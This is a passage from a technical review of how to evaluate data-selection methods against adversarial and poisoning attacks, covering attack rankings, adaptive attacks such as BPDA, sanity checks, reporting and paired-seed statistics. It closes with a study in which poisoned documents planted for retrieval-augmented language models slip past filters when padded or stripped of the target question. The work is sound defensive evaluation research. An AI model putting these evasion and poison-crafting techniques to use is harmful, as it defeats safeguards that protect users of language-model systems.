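FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack all limit how far pixel values may change, so a ranking based on them is weak evidence of how the methods would rank under attacks that change images in other ways. Dolatabadi and colleagues also applied their method to perceptual adversarial training, which replaces the limit on pixel values with a learned measure of how different two images look. They then tested the networks against attacks not used in training, including StAdv, which shifts parts of the image slightly, and ReColor, which changes its colours.

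On a 12-class version of ImageNet, networks trained on the whole pool and on halves selected by Craig and GradMatch had almost the same average robust accuracy across five such attacks (53.2, 53.1 and 53.2 per cent respectively), but their ranking depended on the attack. Under the version of AutoAttack that limits the total length of the perturbation, the whole pool led with 57.4 per cent, about six points ahead of both subsets. Under StAdv it scored only 19.3 per cent, compared with 37.5 for Craig and 35.8 for GradMatch.

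The pattern was weaker on CIFAR-10. In the earlier paper by Dolatabadi and colleagues, training on the whole pool beat training on either subset by about four points under both forms of AutoAttack, but trailed both subsets by less than a point under StAdv and ReColor.

### Synthetic training sets

A wider comparison of attacks comes from dataset distillation, which creates a tiny training set instead of selecting one. The engineer starts with a few images per class and adjusts their pixels until training on them has nearly the same effect as training on the whole pool. Some methods match the gradients that the two sets produce, while others match average features or the path that the network's weights take during training. The resulting images often don't look like photographs and don't have to appear in the pool, so these benchmarks can show how far attacks agree, but not which selection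 rule is best.

*DD-RobustBench* (2024) tests six distillation methods with FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and CW (Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack). Five of the methods (DC, DSA, DM, MTT and TESLA) use the same small convolutional network. The table gives Kendall's tau for their rankings, calculated from the published robust accuracies. Five methods form only ten pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.2.

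| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, 10 images per class | CIFAR-10, 50 per class | CIFAR-100, 10 per class | CIFAR-100, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FGSM and AutoAttack | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| PGD and AutoAttack | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

PGD was a good substitute for AutoAttack in ranking these methods, but FGSM was not. In all four settings, the method that ranked first under FGSM was second or third under AutoAttack. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-10, DC scored five points higher than TESLA under FGSM but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack.

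The sixth method, SRe2L, changes rank more sharply. With 50 images per class on CIFAR-100, it was first of six under FGSM, with 15.1 per cent, second under PGD, with 8.0, and last under AutoAttack, with 2.1. However, SRe2L used a ResNet-18, so the network may explain this result as much as the synthetic images do. The drop from PGD to AutoAttack is still a reason for caution about PGD, because both attacks were run on the same network and AutoAttack broke about three quarters of the images that PGD did not.

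On TinyImageNet with 50 images per class, the five methods that share a network scored between 0.26 and 0.83 per cent under AutoAttack. A ranking means very little when scores are this low. Ramesh and colleagues presumably avoided this problem by using a smaller budget.

Robust accuracy can also favour networks that have learnt very little. *DD-RobustBench* reports that a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 had 84.5 per cent clean accuracy and 12.4 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. A network trained on ten synthetic images made by DC, one per class, had 29.7 per cent clean accuracy but 18.2 per cent under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy alone would therefore rank the ten images above the full training set of 50,000. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 10 per cent on clean images and under any attack.

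### When the attack also chooses the data

EasyCore and the methods for adversarial training select images using the same kind of gradient that PGD uses in the test, which makes some results less informative. This is less serious than testing on the training data, since the test images are new and the attacker uses the finished network's gradients.

The finding that images with a high AIGN are easier to attack is close to true by definition, at least for images that the proxy has trained on. AIGN measures the average length of the input gradient, and for a small budget, FGSM raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in that gradient. Ramesh and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks trained on different subsets. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 60 per cent, the EasyCore network was more robust than the one trained on a random subset when they attacked easy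 test images that neither network had trained on.

A selection score can also miss the same vulnerabilities as the test attack. *Data-Efficient and Robust Coreset Selection via Sparse Adversarial Perturbations* (Shinde and Madabhushi, 2025), a workshop paper, scores images with a sparse form of FGSM, which takes one step and changes only some of the pixels. If the full step overshoots, as in the earlier example of δ − 2δ², a vulnerable image will look resilient. Testing the final network with FGSM could repeat the mistake, while PGD or an attack without gradients might not. The flaw doesn't have to carry over, because the network trains on the clean images rather than the perturbed ones, but an evaluator needs a different attack to check whether it has.

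Tuning the same method can also make a test less independent. Each score has a "top" version, which keeps the most sensitive images, and a "bottom" version, which keeps the most resilient. On CIFAR-10, Shinde and Madabhushi found that the bottom versions did better with very small subsets, beating the DeepFool rule by up to 15.1 per cent, and that the top versions overtook them at selection ratios of 20 to 30 per cent. Someone who wanted a robust network might pick the version with the higher accuracy under FGSM and report that accuracy as the result, but the choice would have favoured whichever version happened to suit FGSM.

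The results of Li and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a shared attack can inflate the measured robustness of selection methods. Both of their rules use adversarial perturbations to choose images, and the networks then train on perturbed images too. Robust accuracy always fell when AutoAttack replaced PGD at 8/255, but it fell 0.2 to 2.5 points further for each rule than for training on the whole pool, in all four combinations of loss and dataset. Part of this extra fall may come from training on less data rather than from how the rules chose it, and a random subset of the same size would have helped to separate the two.

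## Which attacks should an evaluation include, and what should it report?

An evaluation needs a fixed attack, run with the same settings on every method, so that results are comparable. It also needs an adaptive attack, built to defeat one particular method, to test whether that method withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Most of the guidance on both comes from research on test-time defences, many of which looked strong until researchers tested them properly.

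### The case for a fixed attack

If every research group chose its own ε and number of steps, a difference between two papers' results could come from the attacks rather than the methods. RobustBench, which Brooks and colleagues describe as a standard benchmark for test-time robustness, avoids this by running AutoAttack on every network. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly gave every poisoning attack the same randomly chosen targets. Earlier papers had often tested a single pair of classes, such as poisoned frogs and a target plane, and success rates changed dramatically when the pairs were chosen at random.

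Using the same attack on every method can also reveal patterns across methods. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, measured the adversarial robustness of defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a network's training images. Among defences that try to limit what the network retains about its data, lower robust accuracy almost perfectly predicted better privacy. Each percentage point of reduced leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the perturbation size. They could not have found this relationship if each defence had faced a different attack, and testing only one perturbation size would have hidden how much the loss varies.

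Fast attacks are also useful for early screening. Someone with twenty variants of a selection rule can test the trained networks with FGSM or PGD-20 and drop the worst before running the much slower AutoAttack. Passing this screen doesn't show that a network is robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise against using FGSM as the only attack, partly because many defences stop it almost completely and still fail against other attacks.

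### The case for adaptive attacks

A network is robust if no attack within the stated limits succeeds, so one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness. The failure of existing attacks is weak evidence of robustness because researchers tuned those attacks on older defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to work out what could defeat the new method and then try it. Like cryptographers, they assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a random seed, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

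Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, without exceeding the perturbation limits in the original papers. One of their techniques, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real step when computing the network's output, but replaces it with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence cleans up each image but barely changes it, the attacker can calculate the gradient as though the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

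By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defences they studied. In many cases, the original evaluators had reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Other attacks optimised the wrong objective. One defence classified each image and then ran a detector for the predicted class, which could reject the image. The original attack also raised the scores of detectors for other classes, which wasted part of its perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class, pushed the classifier towards it and then fooled only that class's detector. Robust accuracy fell from 30 to 11 per cent. They recommend a consistent loss, for which a higher value always indicates a stronger attack.

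An attack on a randomised defence also needs to average gradients over several random draws at each step. One of the thirteen defences deleted random pixels and reconstructed the image before classifying it. Its accuracy under PGD was 35 per cent when each step used the gradient for one random deletion, and 15 per cent when each step averaged the gradients for 40.

No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack therefore can't replace an attack designed for the method being tested.

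### Which lessons apply to data selection

Data-selection researchers can follow the advice to state a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In a selection test, the attacker might know the proxy, the selection ratio and the rest of the pool. The capabilities include how many examples the attacker can alter or add and how much each one can be changed.

The advice about consistent losses also applies here. An attacker who maximises only the chance that the poisons are selected may end up with poisons that have little effect, as Zhi and colleagues did with one of their triggers. The loss must also reward the harm the poisons do once selected.

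BPDA suggests one way to build an adaptive attack on a selection rule, although this use of it is an inference and not a tested method. Suppose a rule keeps every image that scores above 0.8, and a poison scores 0.6. When calculating gradients, the attacker could replace the yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient, with the smooth weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.8)/0.1))

where s is the poison's score. At a score of 0.6, the weight is about 0.12 and its slope is about 1.05, so the gradient now shows which pixel changes would help. He would still run the real rule to see whether the poison gets in, and he would still have to estimate what training on it does.

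Averaging gradients might help an attack on a selection rule that shuffles the pool into random batches or retrains its proxy with a secret seed. This may not be enough, since Zhi and colleagues found that optimising poisons on several networks at once did not help.

Some of the guidance applies only to test-time attacks. For example, extra steps should never make a test-time attack weaker, but they can make a poisoning attack less effective even when they improve it against the proxy.

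Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does. If one attack fools the network on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools it on images 21 to 50, accuracy is 70 per cent under either attack alone but 50 per cent when both are counted. Each attacked pool produces a different network, so an evaluator can't combine results across pools this way, but can report each method's worst result. With targeted poisons, the evaluator can count a target image as protected only if every attack on it fails.

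### Matching attacks to claims

The table below gives a minimum test for each claim someone might make about a selection method. "Established" means published guidelines or benchmarks support the practice, at least for test-time defences or poisoning attacks. "Inference" means the recommendation follows from the experiments above but is not a standard.

| Claim | Attacks to include | What to measure | Status |
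|---|---|---|---|
| The method tolerates a perturbed pool | PGD on a stated share of the pool; FGSM for comparison with older results | Clean accuracy; share of selected images that are perturbed | Inference |
| The method resists poisoning | Gradient matching when training from scratch; Bullseye Polytope for transfer learning; a strong poison against general accuracy, such as class-targeted PGD, if the claim covers that | Attack success rate and clean accuracy | Established for using the same targets and budget for every attack; inference for the choice of attacks |
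| The method resists an informed attacker | An attack designed around the rule, the proxy and the selection ratio | Share of poisons selected; attack success rate or clean accuracy | Established as a principle for test-time defences; inference for selection |
| The selected data produce a network that is robust at test time | AutoAttack, PGD at several budgets, and an adaptive attack if training or inference is unusual | Robust accuracy and clean accuracy | Established for the attacks; inference for using them to rank selection methods |

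For the first two claims, the evaluator should attack only part of the pool, so that the rule has clean images to find.

For a defence meant to improve robustness in general, Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing with random rotations and shifts, common kinds of image damage and increasing amounts of random noise. They warn against training on these changes. By the same reasoning, an engineer who uses them to tune a selection rule shouldn't then report them as an independent test.

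### Sanity checks

Both Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues describe signs that a test-time attack has failed. An evaluator can check the following:

- PGD should succeed at least as often as FGSM, and doubling its steps should make little further difference.
- Accuracy should fall as ε grows and reach zero if the attacker has no limit. With a budget of half the brightness range, he can turn every image solid grey, so no network can then do better than random guessing.
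- Attacks that use the network's gradients should beat both attacks that don't and random noise.
- An adaptive attack should clearly beat one that ignores the defence.

The first check would have exposed a problem with Sabre, a published defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that Sabre's accuracy in its original evaluation was higher under 100 iterations of PGD than under one step of FGSM. According to the paper's subtitle, fixing one line of code breaks the defence.

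Tramèr and colleagues got a clue from the last check when they tested a defence that mixes each image with others before classifying it. Accuracy was 63.4 per cent under an attack that ignored the mixing, and the original adaptive attack lowered it only to about 57 per cent. When they included the mixing in every gradient calculation, accuracy fell to 43.9 per cent, close to the 42.5 per cent for the same network without the defence.

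Passing the checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy every item on their list, and that one of the strongest defences of the time did not.

Attacked-pool tests need controls instead, because greater ε or more steps need not lower clean accuracy. These controls are inferences from the problems in the published results:

- **Clean pool:** the same rule at the same ratio on unmodified data.
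- **Random selection:** a random subset of the attacked pool at the same ratio.
- **No selection:** training on the whole attacked pool. For targeted poisons and backdoors, this control gives the success rate that the rule has to reduce.

The evaluator should use the same network and training recipe for all of these. It also helps to do separate runs, some with a fixed number of epochs and others with a fixed number of weight updates, because when only epochs are fixed, a model trained on a small subset gets fewer updates than one trained on the whole pool.

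### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack setting and how they chose it, and to release their code and trained models. The value of released code is easy to underestimate. When Athalye and colleagues examined the nine conference defences, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than evaluating their security. For data selection, a full report would include:

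- **Attack:** its name, loss, number of steps, step size, random starts and restarts.
- **Budget:** ε and the norm, which is the way of measuring the size of a perturbation.
- **Pool:** the number and share of examples attacked, how the attacker chose them, and the file format in which the evaluator saved them.
- **Proxies:** the network used to craft the attack, the network used for selection, and the data each one trained on.
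- **Selection:** the selection ratio, and whether the rule keeps equal numbers from each class.
- **Training:** the final network, the number of epochs and any data augmentation.
- **Repeats:** the number of seeds, and whether each seed repeats the attack and the selection or only the final training.
- **Compute:** the cost of the attack, the selection and the training, listed separately.

An ε value means little without its norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to each pixel value, whereas the ℓ2 norm limits the length of the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can therefore change every value by only about 2.3/255, or change a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

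An evaluation should also report the number of trials behind each attack success rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate the standard error of a success rate p from N trials as √(p(1 − p)/N). At a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 trials and about 16 with ten. The original CIFAR-10 tests of the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten. Results for one exact target image may also overstate the danger when the target is a physical object. Feature collision succeeded in only 7 per cent of trials when Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally.

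### Comparing methods with paired seeds

When an evaluator compares two selection methods, the tests should share as much randomness as possible. For each seed, the evaluator generates one attacked pool, gives it to both methods, and trains their final networks from the same starting weights. The evaluator then analyses the difference in accuracy for each seed. Some pools and starting weights give higher accuracy with both methods, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation.

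This invented example compares methods A and B over five seeds. The first two columns give clean accuracy in per cent after a PGD attack on the pool, and the rest are in percentage points.

| Seed | A, PGD | B, PGD | A's lead, PGD | A's lead, FGSM | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | 44.1 | 1.1 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 47.0 | 46.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 43.8 | 42.3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 |
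| 4 | 46.1 | 45.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 43.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 45.3 | 44.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

A 95 per cent confidence interval for a mean difference d̄ over five seeds is

d̄ ± 2.78 × s/√5

where s is the standard deviation of the five differences and 2.78 comes from the t distribution. Under PGD, the interval for A's lead runs from 0.8 to 1.4 points, so A is better. If the evaluator had treated the ten accuracies as unrelated runs, the interval would have been −1.0 to 3.2, and he could not have told which method was better.

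Under FGSM, B has the higher average, but the interval for A's lead is −0.9 to 0.3, so the two methods may be equally good. The interval for the change in lead is 0.5 to 2.3, so the choice of attack affects how far A is ahead, but there is no firm evidence that it reverses the ranking.

Nine methods give 36 pairs to compare. If all nine were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the 5 per cent level. An evaluator can choose in advance the few comparisons that matter, or divide the 5 per cent threshold by 36. The stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but requires more seeds to detect small differences.

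The spread between random seeds is a poor measure of uncertainty if changing the seed barely changes the test. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) used five seeds in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a study of filters for retrieved documents, but the filters saw nearly the same documents each time, so the spread between seeds would have made the results look far too precise. They instead used a paired cluster bootstrap. They resampled the 40 test questions with replacement, kept all five seeds for each question, and recalculated the difference between two filters. They repeated this 1,000 times to measure how much the difference depended on the choice of questions. An evaluator of targeted poisons could resample target images in the same way, since some targets are much easier to attack than others.

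### A good ranking can hide a bad threshold

Kumar and Sahaym tested filters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents to help it answer a question. An attacker plants false documents in the collection, and the filter is meant to block them before they reach the model. The study doesn't concern training data, but it is relevant here because a selection method may also use a suspicion score to decide what to remove.

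One common measure of such a score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. On a collection of medical documents, Kumar and Sahaym's filter reached an AUROC of 1 and missed no poison. They then padded the poisoned documents with shuffled words until they were as long as normal ones. AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the filter missed 98.6 per cent of the poison at the threshold it was using.

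The filter had learnt to give short documents higher scores, so padding the poisoned documents lowered theirs. Most still scored higher than most clean documents, but almost all fell below the deployed threshold. A new threshold that blocked 5 per cent of clean documents would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1 per cent. In a separate test with three seeds, removing document length from the inputs cut the miss rate at the deployed threshold from 98.8 to 2.6 per cent. The failure was partly specific to this model, because a different type of classifier using the same inputs missed no poisoned documents.

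A filter can also score well on a test by detecting traces of how researchers built the poison. In one widely used attack, the code puts the target question at the start of every poisoned document. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only that question, the miss rate of another filter, RAGuard, rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent. An image-selection rule might similarly detect a difference in file format instead of the perturbation, so the evaluator should process clean and attacked images the same way.

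Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations, and 12 of them did not report the false-positive rate (the share of clean documents wrongly blocked) at the threshold in use. For data selection, the equivalent figures are the share of poisons kept and the share of clean examples dropped, both measured at the selection ratio the engineer will use.

AUROC alone would not be enough. If a filter for training images had the same error rates as the padded-document test at the new threshold, it would drop 2,475 clean images and leave about 160 poisons in a pool of 49,500 clean images and 500 poisons. Yang and colleagues needed only about 40 effective poisons for gradient matching to succeed, so an attack could still succeed despite an AUROC of 0.953.
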